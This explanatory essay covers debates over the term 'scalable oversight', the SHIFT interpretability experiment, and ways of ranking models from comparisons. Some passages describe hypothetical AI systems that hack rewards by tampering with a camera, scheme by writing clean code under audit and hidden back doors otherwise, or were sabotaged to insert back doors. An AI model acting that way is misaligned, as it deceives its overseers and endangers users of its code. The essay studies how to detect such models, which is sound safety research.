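# What "scalable oversight" should mean: comparing models, measuring their quality, or judging their actions

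## Where the term comes from and how the dispute began

Scalable oversight is the usual name for the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. The problem arises from how developers train these systems. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate what a system did, and the developer adjusts the system to do more of what they rated highly. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all used versions of RLHF on their best-known language models. The method works as long as the ratings are right. Once the raters run short of time or can no longer tell good work from bad, it trains the system to produce whatever they happen to like.

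Most researchers would accept that description, but it doesn't settle whether the term covers only checking particular pieces of work, or whether a method for looking inside an AI system and telling if people can trust it in general would also count. The question came up in April 2024, after Sam Marks used the phrase in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024) more loosely than one of his readers liked. The exchange that followed is short and friendly, and the reader called his own point a nitpick, but the answer affects which experiments count as progress on the problem, and researchers describe many experiments as scalable oversight.

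### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Suppose a company has an AI that fixes bugs. When someone gives it a bug report, the AI reads some source files, edits a few, runs the tests and submits a proposed change. A human reviewer reads the change and grades it from 1 to 10, and the company uses the grades to train the AI further.

The AI here is the *model*, meaning a trained AI system considered as everything it would do on every input, including bug reports that nobody has written yet. A *trajectory* is the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions in one run. For a single bug report, it includes the report, the files the model opened, the commands it ran and the change it submitted. The *overseer* is whoever does the assessing, which may be the reviewer alone, another AI, or the reviewer with an AI assistant that points out suspicious lines. The grades are the *training signal*,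 the scores or labels from which a model learns.

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a model and a trajectory. A trajectory has an end, so a patient reviewer can read all of it. To judge a model, people have to read a sample of its trajectories and guess about the rest.

The simplest way the review might fail is that the AI submits five thousand changes a day and the reviewers only have time to read a hundred of them properly. A worse problem is that some changes are too hard to judge. If a change rewrites cryptographic code, the reviewer may read every line and see the tests pass, but still be unable to tell whether it opens a security hole. She might then give it an 8 because it looks professional.

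The reviewer can also grade a change correctly and still learn little about the model. Suppose she reads a small, clean fix and gives it a 9, but the same model would slip a back door into another company's code next month. The two sides in 2024 disagreed about whether this last problem is a failure of oversight or of something else that deserves another name.

### The definitions of 2016 and 2022

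Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues brought the term into use in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. Scalable oversight was the problem of training a system well when people can give it only limited oversight. A user who spent a few hours inspecting the office could judge quite accurately how well the robot had cleaned it, but no user will do that after every run. Most of the time the robot gets feedback that is easier to collect, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can do well on these measures by hiding the dirt.

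They also gave the problem a more exact form, which they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Suppose the robot completes N runs, and run i deserves a grade r(i). The goal is a high average grade over all N runs. But during training the robot sees r(i) for only a small fraction of them, so it has to learn as much as it can from those few grades.

Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defined the term by difficulty, as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Systems did not yet outperform people that broadly, so the team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, studied the problem by having people answer questions outside their expertise with the help of an unreliable model.

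Neither group used this notation, but it covers both definitions. Let g(i) be the grade the overseer gives to run i. In the 2016 problem, g(i) equals r(i) wherever a careful inspection has taken place, but most of the g(i) are missing. In the 2022 problem, every run may have a g(i), but it may differ from r(i). More data does not remove these errors, because training raises g(i), and one way for a model to raise g(i) is to find the kinds of run that the overseer grades too generously.

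If correct grades exist but are too expensive to collect in large numbers, the developer can train a second system to predict them from the few available, or have the inspectors focus on the runs that would teach the most. Neither method helps much when the grades themselves are wrong, because a system that learns to predict the overseer's grades will also learn her mistakes. The developer then needs better grades, which usually means giving the overseer some kind of help.

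The line between the two is not sharp. The reviewer who couldn't judge the cryptographic change in an afternoon might manage it with a month and three specialists, in which case she only lacked time and help. But there are presumably changes that no team of reviewers would ever judge correctly unaided. The 2016 framing is little help with these, because it assumes that an accurate inspection is always possible in principle, even if it takes a lot of time and labor.

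Both groups were asking where a good training signal would come from, not how to tell a trustworthy model from an untrustworthy one. Amodei and colleagues had a separate entry on their list for robustness to distributional shift, which occurs when a system meets inputs unlike those it trained on. The back door in next month's code would fit more naturally under that entry. But their version of scalable oversight also requires the robot to do well on all N runs, including those nobody inspects, so from the beginning the term included some question about how a model behaves when nobody is grading.

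### What Marks wrote

Marks published his post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, on 18 April 2024. He and his co-authors had just released a preprint in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He wrote the post to explain what their new technique was good for, and he placed the technique in a broader programme that he named *cognition-based oversight*. Cognition-based oversight evaluates a model by whether it is doing the intended thinking rather than by whether its inputs and outputs look right.

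Marks got there by explaining why an argument for safety that he wished were sound fails. Developers train models to score highly on a scoring function. If every model with a top score were good, meaning that it robustly behaved as people want, training would produce good models by default. In practice, the scoring function is mostly the approval of human evaluators, which bad models can also earn. He gave two examples. A *sycophantic reward hacker* does what looks good to the overseer even when the overseer would not want it. Told to keep a diamond in a vault, and judged by whether the diamond shows up on camera, it tampers with the camera. A *situationally aware schemer* behaves well only when it expects someone to catch bad behaviour. His example was a model that writes clean code under close audit and hides back doors in its other code.

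He concluded from this that the core problem is telling good models from bad ones that sometimes do things people don't like, which can be very hard, especially when the bad ones are trying to look good. He then deliberately made the problem harder by assuming that nobody can tell the two models apart by their inputs and outputs. He proposed a technical exercise with this restriction and gave a first solution to a simple case.

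The objection was to how he connected all this to the existing term. In the original opening he promised to review "a simplified formulation of scalable oversight: discriminating good vs. bad models", and he used nearly the same words as a section heading. He qualified this in a footnote, saying that researchers typically take scalable oversight to go beyond the narrow problem of identifying which of two models is good and which is bad. He focused on the narrow problem because it was crisp and, he thought, held most of the technical difficulty.

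Marks treated the comparison of two models as a simplified stand-in for something larger, and never claimed that the comparison was scalable oversight itself. He didn't say what the larger thing was, but the word "simplified" suggests that it is also about whether models are good.

### The objection

A commenter on the post liked the research and agreed with nearly all of it, but thought Marks was using "scalable oversight" in a nonstandard and confusing way. To explain why, he first guessed that the larger problem Marks had in mind was finding a metric for how good a model is. You could use such a metric to compare two models by their values and, with luck, to train models.

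The word "metric" is therefore the commenter's, part of his guess at what Marks meant. The guess is reasonable, because if picking the better of two models is the simplified problem, scoring any single model is an obvious candidate for the full one. In his reply, Marks neither disputed this reading nor adopted it as a definition.

The commenter's own definition was much narrower. He took scalable oversight to be the problem of making better procedures for judging how good a model's actions are on a particular trajectory. He explicitly excluded the question of whether the model would behave badly on some other trajectory that nobody is considering. By this definition, the reviewer who correctly gave a clean fix a 9 has no oversight problem, even though her company may have a dangerous model.

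He believed this was also the standard meaning, citing his own earlier use of the term, another researcher's use, and his reading of the 2016 and 2022 papers. His reading of the 2022 paper seems right, since Bowman and colleagues were asking whether people could reach correct answers to given questions. The 2016 paper supports him less clearly, because the cleaning robot is still supposed to do well on the ungraded runs. The commenter also gave reasons of principle, mainly that the wider usage would make scalable oversight cover the whole safety problem.

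The commenter also offered Marks a replacement for the passage. He suggested saying that we sometimes can't determine from behaviour whether a model is bad. One possible cause is a failure of scalable oversight, where we can't tell whether the model's current actions are good. The other is that its actions so far are fine but it may do something bad later, because it meets a new kind of input or because the failure is very rare, and training cannot fix that. Marks could then say that he was interested in the special case of two models with no known example on which they behave differently. In the example of the bug-fixing AI, the commenter would use "scalable oversight" for the problem of the unreadable cryptographic change, but not for that of the back door in next month's code.

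### Marks's answer and his edits

Marks agreed that his use of the term in the post was nonstandard and added that it conflicted with his usual usage. He also agreed that consistent terminology matters, though probably less than the commenter thought, and said he wished he had been more careful.

Marks conceded only part of the point. He wrote that the technical exercise in the post might not be scalable oversight, but that the uses he expected for it were, such as building detectors for particular kinds of bad output or flagging the runs that deserve a closer look. He had also found the label useful, both for his own thinking and for explaining the work to people who assumed that interpretability had nothing to do with oversight. The first defence relies on the commenter's narrow definition, because Marks was arguing that his work qualified by helping people judge particular outputs.

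Marks then revised the post. The opening now introduces a review of how to tell good models from bad ones "and its relationship to scalable oversight", and the heading that had called this a simplification of scalable oversight now reads "Discriminating models". Marks explains that researchers who want to tell models apart typically get them to produce importantly different outputs and then work out which output is better. He uses "scalable oversight" to mean this last step, judging the outputs. This usage is close to what the commenter had asked for.

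Marks kept a line describing cognition-based oversight as a class of approaches to scalable oversight, though he granted that "could be useful for" might be more careful. He also kept the title, whose second half presents the exercise as "a model problem for applying interpretability to scalable oversight", because he could not come up with a clear term for working out whether a model is good or bad. If he wrote that he wanted to use interpretability to "evaluate models", he expected people to think of "evals", which usually means tests for dangerous capabilities.

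About a year later, the Alignment Forum's *Scalable Oversight* page, which collects posts on the subject, still had Marks's post at the top of its list under the original title, even though Marks had already described that title as questionable. The page was marked as a stub and didn't define the term, so a newcomer looking for a definition would have seen that title first.

### How others have used the term

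In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (July 2024) gave a working definition close to the commenter's. It describes scalable oversight as the problem of developing techniques for assessing whether an action "taken or proposed by an AI" is good, even when the AI is very smart and knowledgeable. Including proposed actions matters in practice because a company can review a change before merging it, so this kind of oversight can block a bad action as well as produce a grade for training.

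Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, used the term differently in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He said that he usually thinks of it as trying to train AIs to help people supervise. The hope is that judging work is easier than producing it, so a human judge with an AI assistant can keep up with a model that does the work better than she could. In this sense, scalable oversight is a family of methods more than a problem. A reviewer who caught the security hole by paying three specialists would have solved her oversight problem in the commenter's sense without using any of the methods Leike had in mind.

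The glossary of LessWrong, a forum with many of the same contributors, has also defined the term both as a method and as a problem. As of December 2025, its *Scalable Oversight* entry described an approach in which AIs supervise each other, often with several weak ones watching a stronger one. By 17 April 2026, an editor had changed the entry to define the term as the problem of reliably supervising the outputs of AIs, even as they become smarter than humans.

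This is weak evidence of standard usage, because a glossary entry can change quickly and all of these people belong to a fairly small community. They mostly talk about actions and outputs, which favours the commenter's view, but unlike him, none of them explicitly excludes a model's behaviour on other runs.

### Three candidate meanings

In the exchange, "scalable oversight" could mean three things. *Pairwise discrimination* means identifying the good model when given one good and one bad. Marks used it as a simplified problem, and nobody in the exchange wanted to limit the term to it. A *model-quality metric* is a procedure that scores how good any single model is. It comes from the commenter's attempt to reconstruct the wider sense behind Marks's footnote. *Trajectory-level oversight*, the commenter's own definition, means assessing how good a model's actions are on a given trajectory,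 without asking what it would do on others.

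## Telling a good model from a bad one

Pairwise discrimination is the easiest of the three meanings to state exactly, because the solver is promised that exactly one of the two models is good. Computer scientists call this a promise problem. The solver may rely on the promise, and if the promise is false, any answer is acceptable.

A good model has to behave well on every input, so a model that writes clean code for every customer except one is bad, even if that customer rarely uses it.

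The promise makes the task easier than it looks. Suppose the company with the bug-fixing AI has two versions of it and knows that a saboteur interfered with the training of one. Its engineers don't have to decide how much suspicious behaviour is too much. They only have to find out which version shows more of it, and even a coin toss will be right half the time. Normally a company has one model and no promise, and if it compared two bad models anyway, the method would still name a winner. (People can build scores out of many comparisons, as chess federations do with ratings, but that takes more than one pair.)

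### Finding a difference, then judging it

Under the usual template Marks described, the engineers would send both versions of the bug-fixing AI the same bug reports until they got back two changes that differed in some important way. A reviewer would then decide between them.

In his revised post, Marks calls the reviewer's step scalable oversight. He was worried about cases where people can't easily tell good outputs from bad ones, so the reviewer needs more than the outputs themselves. She might have the two models debate which change is better and read the transcript, or ask a model to split its work into small steps that she can check one by one. Both methods help her judge work she already has.

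With either method, she still has to find the right work to judge. If nobody tries the bug reports that trigger the sabotaged version's back door, both versions will submit clean fixes, and grading them correctly won't show which version is safe.

Marks ruled out the template altogether by assuming that the two models are "effectively" behaviourally identical, an assumption he admitted was subtle. Two real models will almost never give the same output on everything, so the assumption is mostly that nobody can tell which differences matter. To avoid arguing about the limits of human judgement, he moved to a simpler setting where the outputs could be exactly the same.

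### Two classifiers that agree on every test

The simpler setting uses classifiers, systems that only sort inputs into categories such as true and false. Marks called the exercise discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. It has three ingredients:

- A task described in ordinary language, which fixes a full distribution D of inputs x with their correct labels y.
- Two classifiers, C1 and C2. One of them does the intended task, at least approximately. The other does a different task, possibly a closely related one, and is less accurate on D.
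- An ambiguous subset A of D, on which the two classifiers always give the same answer.

The researcher must say which classifier is more accurate on D. She can draw as many inputs as she likes from A and look inside both networks as they process them, but she can't use any correctly labelled example on which the classifiers disagree, because that would reveal the answer.

Outputs on A can't settle the question, whatever she does with them:

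Let S(C) be any score computed from the triples (x, C(x), y) with x in A. Since C1(x) = C2(x) for every x in A, both classifiers produce the same triples, so S(C1) = S(C2).

The two classifiers would get equal scores whether the score came from a formula or from a panel of experts with unlimited time and every correct label in A. A small gap in accuracy is not reassuring either. If a share p of D lies outside A, the accuracies of the two classifiers on D can differ by at most p. If p is one in a thousand, the bad classifier is at most a tenth of a percentage point less accurate, but all the cases that anyone cares about may lie outside A.

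Marks distinguished two versions of the exercise. In the hard version, the researcher gets no inputs for the task from outside A. In the relaxed version, she gets such inputs, including some on which the classifiers disagree, but not the correct labels. A benchmark on measurement tampering from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses the relaxed version. In both versions, she may use other unlabelled text, such as the underlying language model's training data.

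The two versions fall on different sides of the 2024 dispute. In the relaxed version, the classifiers' outputs differ, and the researcher only lacks someone who can say which are right. This is the commenter's problem of judging what a model did on a given occasion, and an overseer who could do that reliably would solve the exercise. In the hard version, even an infallible overseer wouldn't help, because both classifiers give the same output in every case she could judge. Marks wanted progress on the hard version more because he wasn't sure developers would have many inputs that reveal the difference.

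### The diamond and the camera

One of Marks's two examples of the exercise uses the smart vault. Each input contains information such as sensor readings and the vault's planned actions, together with a measurement of whether the diamond appears on the vault camera. The correct label is whether the diamond is really in the vault. The good classifier outputs this label, while the bad one outputs whether the diamond appears on camera.

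| What happened | Diamond on camera | Diamond in vault | Good classifier | Bad classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary theft | no | no | no | no |
| Theft, with a photograph put in front of the lens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Camera breaks | no | yes | yes | no |

The ambiguous subset contains the cases where the camera is accurate: the quiet days and the ordinary thefts. A researcher working on the hard version sees only these cases, and both classifiers label them all correctly. In the relaxed version, she would also see the sensor readings from the day of the photograph, but without being told that the diamond was gone.

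The other example is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. The classifiers label factual statements true or false. The good one gives the best guess of a model smarter than any human, and the bad one gives the best guess of a smart human. They agree on the ambiguous subset, which consists of statements that smart people can judge reliably, such as "Paris is the capital of France." They may disagree on a claim that people can't check, such as that no input will ever make a certain program return a certain bad output. People would most want the better answer in cases like this.

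In both examples, a wrong rule matches the truth on the easy cases and fails systematically on the others. The two wrong rules differ in how strange they look when someone inspects the classifier's internals. A classifier that reports what the camera shows has to use information about the camera on every input, even when nothing is wrong, while one that imitates a smart human may contain very little that looks out of place.

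### The case for looking inside

Two networks can give the same answers on A but reach them in different ways, and cognition-based oversight depends on this difference. The researcher asks which information influenced the network's answer and whether anyone doing the intended task would need it. If altering the vault classifier's internal information about the camera always changes its answer, she has a reason to distrust the classifier even before a thief tampers with the camera.

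The same idea would apply to the back door in next month's code. A model that behaves well only under audit has to estimate whether an audit is likely, and its behaviour has to depend on that estimate. Marks later suggested that interpretability might detect this difference without any example of the bad behaviour. An honest model may also detect that it is being watched, so the researcher would have to show that a suspect model's output depends on detecting this.

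This is practical only if people can interpret a network's internals. Individual neurons are a poor place to start because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

### The experiment with professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) and tried it on a simple case of the hard version. They used a dataset of professional biographies in which the task is to name the person's profession. They built an ambiguous set containing only male professors and female nurses, so a learner can get every label right from gender alone. They also built a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, to check the results.

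They trained a linear classifier on the ambiguous set, using outputs from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model (70 million parameters) that they left unchanged. On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62% of the time, so it had mostly learned to recognise gender.

To find this out without the balanced set, the team used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations of a language model, meaning the numbers that pass between its parts, as a sum of a few items from a long list:

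activation = f1·v1 + f2·v2 + … + constant + error

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Most of the f's are zero for any one word. People can often say what a feature stands for, such as female names or words about nursing. The team trained autoencoders for many parts of Pythia-70M on general web text and other documents, with 64 times as many features as there are values in an activation. The error term still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

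For each feature, they then estimated how much worse the classifier would do on the ambiguous set if that feature were switched off. Running the network again for every feature would take too long, so they approximated the effect from gradients. They then applied a cut-off, which left the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy.

They read these 67 by hand, looking at the passages that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more or less likely. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". Another responded to "nurse" and "RN". The team judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, and most of these were clearly about gender. Marks considered this enough to tell whether the classifier was any good, and he described the next part as extra credit.

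Marks and colleagues also repaired the classifier. They set the 55 features to zero, which raised profession accuracy on the balanced set to 89%. Then they retrained only the final linear layer on the same ambiguous biographies as before, and accuracy rose to 93%, the same as for a classifier trained directly on balanced data. The table gives the percentages they reported. The last column is the profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups had the lowest.

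| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept baseline | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The human judgements were surprisingly good. When the team cheated by using the balanced set to pick the 55 features with the most influence on gender, they got the same profession accuracy as when they picked features by reading them, and lower accuracy for the worst group. They gave up on picking neurons by reading them, because essentially none of the neurons made sense to them. Using the balanced set to pick neurons gave a profession accuracy of only 75.5%.

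The concept baseline helps show how much of this needed SHIFT. It classifies a biography by how close it is, in the model's internal representation, to twenty words chosen in advance, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". It reached 83.3% without anyone reading any features, so someone who only knew what the task was about could have achieved most of the first improvement. But the method works only if people can list the right concepts beforehand, which is easy for nurses and professors and may be impossible for a task like spotting dishonest code.

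### What the experiment left out

The exercise calls for two classifiers, but the experiment had only one. Marks didn't think this mattered much, and expected that having no good classifier for comparison made the task harder. He is probably right that it did, since it helps to know that exactly one of the two models is good. For an actual pair, he proposed finding and interpreting the important features of both classifiers and choosing the one with fewer red flags.

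But testing the method on a single bad classifier doesn't show how often it would raise a false alarm. A good profession classifier built on the same language model might also rely on a few features that look suspicious to a reader, and counting those features distinguishes the two classifiers only if the good one has clearly fewer. The gap would presumably be large here, because 55 of the 67 features were flagged, but it might not be in other cases.

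A reader of Marks's post raised a different problem. The team had trained the autoencoders on the Pile, a large general collection of text, and used passages from it to interpret the features. The Pile presumably includes text about male nurses and female professors. The reader suspected that SHIFT worked mainly because of such passages, which would make the experiment closer to the relaxed version of the exercise than to the hard one.

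Marks replied that he strongly expected the features to be about as easy to interpret from the ambiguous biographies alone. For example, some responded only to female pronouns, and a reader would notice that. The reader could not strictly rule out that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks thought that hypothesis was a bit crazy. He granted that ruling out such hypotheses could be a more serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviour.

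His own rules allow general unlabelled text, and Marks and colleagues stressed that they used no extra labels and no extra biographies from the dataset, so the experiment formally counts as the hard version. The reader's worry is how far the result would carry over to a task where no general text covers the revealing cases. Marks responded with a prediction but did not test it.

Marks himself expected the method to fail on ELK. He thought that training the autoencoders and finding the influential features would go mostly fine, but that interpreting the features would fail completely. Suppose the bad classifier has a feature for "true according to smart humans". The researcher has to distinguish it from a feature for "true", and she can only do so by looking at which statements activate it. The two features behave the same on every statement she can check, so she can't tell them apart, just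 as she couldn't tell the two classifiers apart.

Interpreting features from the inputs that activate them is a serious limit, because it brings back the dependence on inputs and outputs that cognition-based oversight was supposed to remove. Marks hoped that researchers could eventually understand a feature by its role among other features. Another reader suggested that a smaller clue might be enough. If the classifier used a feature for the asker's intelligence to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it, that would be a warning sign even in ELK. Marks was more hopeful about the vault, where the bad classifier can't avoid using information about cameras.

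### Later tests of SHIFT

Later researchers have mostly used SHIFT to test sparse autoencoders, not to catch bad models. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) gave the human reader's job to a language model and ran the procedure on Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Scores from before and after the language model filtered the features had a correlation of 0.81, and the paper concluded that a much faster version with no judge was a good substitute.

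*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes an automatic version in its standard test suite, called spurious correlation removal. The program trains a biased classifier, finds the features most closely linked to the unwanted attribute, sets a fixed number of them to zero and measures the gain in accuracy on the intended label. A score of 0 means no gain, and 1 means the classifier does as well as one trained on the right labels.

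This task is easier than the original in one important way, because the program is told from the start that gender is the unwanted attribute, whereas the people who read the 67 features had to notice it. A high score would therefore show that people can remove a known fault from a classifier, but not that they can tell when an unfamiliar classifier has one.

Even so, the later scores are well below the original result. Before retraining, the 2024 experiment scores about 0.86 on the same scale, since profession accuracy rose by 26.6 of a possible 31.1 points. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and got an average score of 0.17 with 10 features removed and 0.35 with 500 removed. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark uses an autoencoder at one layer, while Marks and colleagues used them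 throughout the network. Removing features from the larger model did reduce the bias, but came nowhere near eliminating it.

How much it helps depends heavily on the autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 of them and got the best results on Gemma-2-2B from a type called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features in nested layers. With most other types, the score fell as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, perhaps because a concept such as gender splits into many small features and the program removes only some of them. The Matryoshka type had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

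Other teams also found that results were sensitive to the details of training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that autoencoders trained to preserve the language model's final predictions did notably worse on the test, even though they preserved those predictions about as well as others did. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried four pairs of professions, removing 20 gender features each time, and found that naively pooling several autoencoders worked poorly. *Aligned Training* (2026) introduced a training method that beat the standard one in every case on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B the standard method did slightly better when few features were active at once.

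Chanin also gives reasons to distrust the score itself. With 500 features removed, it fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. With 10 removed, it fell for two of the four autoencoders in his main comparison. He also built artificial data with known true features, and on that data the score was negatively correlated with the autoencoder's real quality when the program removed many features. He concluded that nobody should use the test to evaluate autoencoders. The 2024 researchers had found that scores rose over training on average, although their runs were much shorter and they removed 50 features.

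His criticism doesn't affect the original accuracy figures, which came from counting correct answers on balanced biographies. But it means the benchmark scores are poor evidence for or against SHIFT working well on a larger model. The repair worked very well once, on a tiny model with an obvious fault, and has worked only partly since.

Picking out the good model from its features alone matters most for pairwise discrimination, but it has been tested even less. It would be easy to run the reading procedure on both the gender classifier and the one trained on balanced data, hide which is which, and ask someone to pick the good one, but none of these studies did that.

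## Scoring any model with a measure of its quality

Pairwise discrimination relies on a promise that companies rarely have. To decide whether to release its only model, or whether any of several models is good, a company needs a *model-quality metric*, which scores each model separately.

A metric is a function Q that takes any model M and returns a number Q(M), with higher numbers for better models. Q(M) depends on everything M would do, so in practice people can only estimate it. They might average the grades of many single runs, study the network's internals, or both.

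The company can use any metric to compare two models by scoring both and taking the one with the higher score. This solves pairwise discrimination as long as every good model scores higher than every bad one, even if the scores are otherwise wrong. A full metric must also rank two bad models against each other and score a single model on its own, neither of which pairwise discrimination requires.

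Getting from comparisons to a metric is harder. Suppose the company has a perfect discriminator, which always picks the good model from a mixed pair, and runs it on every pair among twelve models, five of which are bad. Each good model beats all five bad ones, so it has at least five wins, while each bad model can beat only the other four bad ones, so it has at most four. The model with the most wins is therefore good, and the same reasoning holds for any mix with at least one good model. But if all twelve are bad, some model still has the most wins, and the company can't tell from the results that it is bad.

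### When comparisons give a ranking

To turn comparisons into a ranking, the company needs a result for every pair, or enough results to infer the rest. If X beats Y and Z also beats Y, either X or Z could be the best.

The comparisons must also be free of cycles. Suppose three reviewers rank three versions of the bug-fixing AI:

- Ana cares most about speed and ranks them X, Y, Z.
- Ben cares most about readable code and ranks them Y, Z, X.
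- Chloe cares most about security and ranks them Z, X, Y.

Ana and Chloe prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Chloe prefer Z to X. Each reviewer's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A score Q that agreed with every majority vote would need Q(X) > Q(Y) > Q(Z) > Q(X), which is impossible.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, a score that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no cycle. The contradiction above shows that a cycle rules out such a score. If there are no ties or cycles, one model beats all the others, another beats all those that remain, and so on, so each model's number of wins can serve as its score. They also showed that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is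 enough. They were writing about rival answers to a prompt, but the argument works for any finite set of things that people compare.

Liu and colleagues showed that if at least three people rank the answers at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. They got a similar result when some answers are more popular than others, within limits. But people judging real models presumably agree far more than that.

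Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of AI judges. For several sets of three models, they had a judge compare the models' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on about 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were close in ability. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. But when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders, they found no cycles among twenty models.

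The pattern looks similar in human votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Statistical models that allow for cycles predicted unseen results hardly any better than those that don't.

So cycles are probably a minor problem when ranking models by how much people like their answers on average. They could be a bigger problem when ranking models by safety, since reviewers may disagree about which kind of harm matters most, but neither study tested that.

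### Scores from noisy comparisons

Real comparisons are also noisy. One version of the AI may write the better fix for Monday's bug report and the worse one for Tuesday's. The usual way to deal with this is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each model i a score s(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

If two models have the same score, each wins half the time. A gap of 1 means the better model wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the formula means finding the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

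The formula can also predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If X beats Y 73% of the time and Y beats Z 73% of the time, the gaps add up to 2, so X should beat Z 88% of the time. This assumes that one number per model is enough. If the company fitted the formula to the votes of Ana, Ben and Chloe, all three versions would get the same score. The formula would then give each version a 50% chance of beating either of the others, although every actual vote was two to one.

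Bakshi and colleagues found a subtler failure. Votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the formula predicts. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that picked a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the votes were as one-sided as the formula would predict if the score gap were 37% larger. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to near-copies sharing most of their strengths and weaknesses, so that people decide on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but a company that used the ordinary scores to compare its new model with the old one would tend to underestimate the improvement.

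### Why the best model may not be good enough

Even if the formula fitted perfectly, it would have a more basic limit. It uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of its predictions, and somebody has to choose where zero is. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) sets one model's score to zero. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for document parsing, sets the models' average score to zero, so a model with a negative score is below that group's average but hasn't necessarily failed at the task.

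Suppose a saboteur has tampered with two versions of the bug-fixing AI. Both put back doors in their code, but one does so less often, and reviewers prefer its work 73% of the time. The company fits the formula and gets scores of 1 and 0. Another company compares two sound versions, one of which writes tidier code. Its reviewers prefer the tidier one 73% of the time, and the formula again gives scores of 1 and 0.

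The two companies have identical data, so no one could calculate from the votes which company has two bad models. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, and neither would adding more models to the comparison, unless someone already knew that one of them was acceptable.

Developers accept this because comparisons are easier to collect than grades. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who doesn't know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is sure that it is better than another answer.

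One remedy is to let raters reject an answer outright. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) treats rejection as an extra option on the same scale. An answer scores zero if raters are as likely to accept it as to reject it, and above zero if they are more likely to accept it. The meaning of zero depends on the raters keeping the same standard.

Chatbot Arena offers a way to check, because its voters can also choose "both are bad". Put simply, a voter has a threshold r, sees two answers of quality q(a) and q(b), and rejects both if the better one falls below r. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions did not change. About 17% of these votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose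 for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late, and across those pairs it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. But relative judgements held steady, as the stronger model's share of the 2024 votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

Chen and colleagues concluded that voters had become harder to please as better models came out. Their data didn't include the text of the prompts, so they can't entirely rule out that people were asking harder questions. But the rise also appeared on simple English prompts, and when they compared voters' later votes with the same voters' earlier ones, so a change in the voters is more likely.

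They could remove most of the drift by using other unchanged models as a reference. For each model, they measured the monthly shift on pairs that excluded it and subtracted that shift from the model's own results, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do the same by keeping a few old models and having its reviewers grade them alongside each new one. This would keep the standard fixed, but the standard could still be wrong. For example, if the reviewers never notice back doors, they will pass old and new models that contain them.

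### Average quality and the worst case

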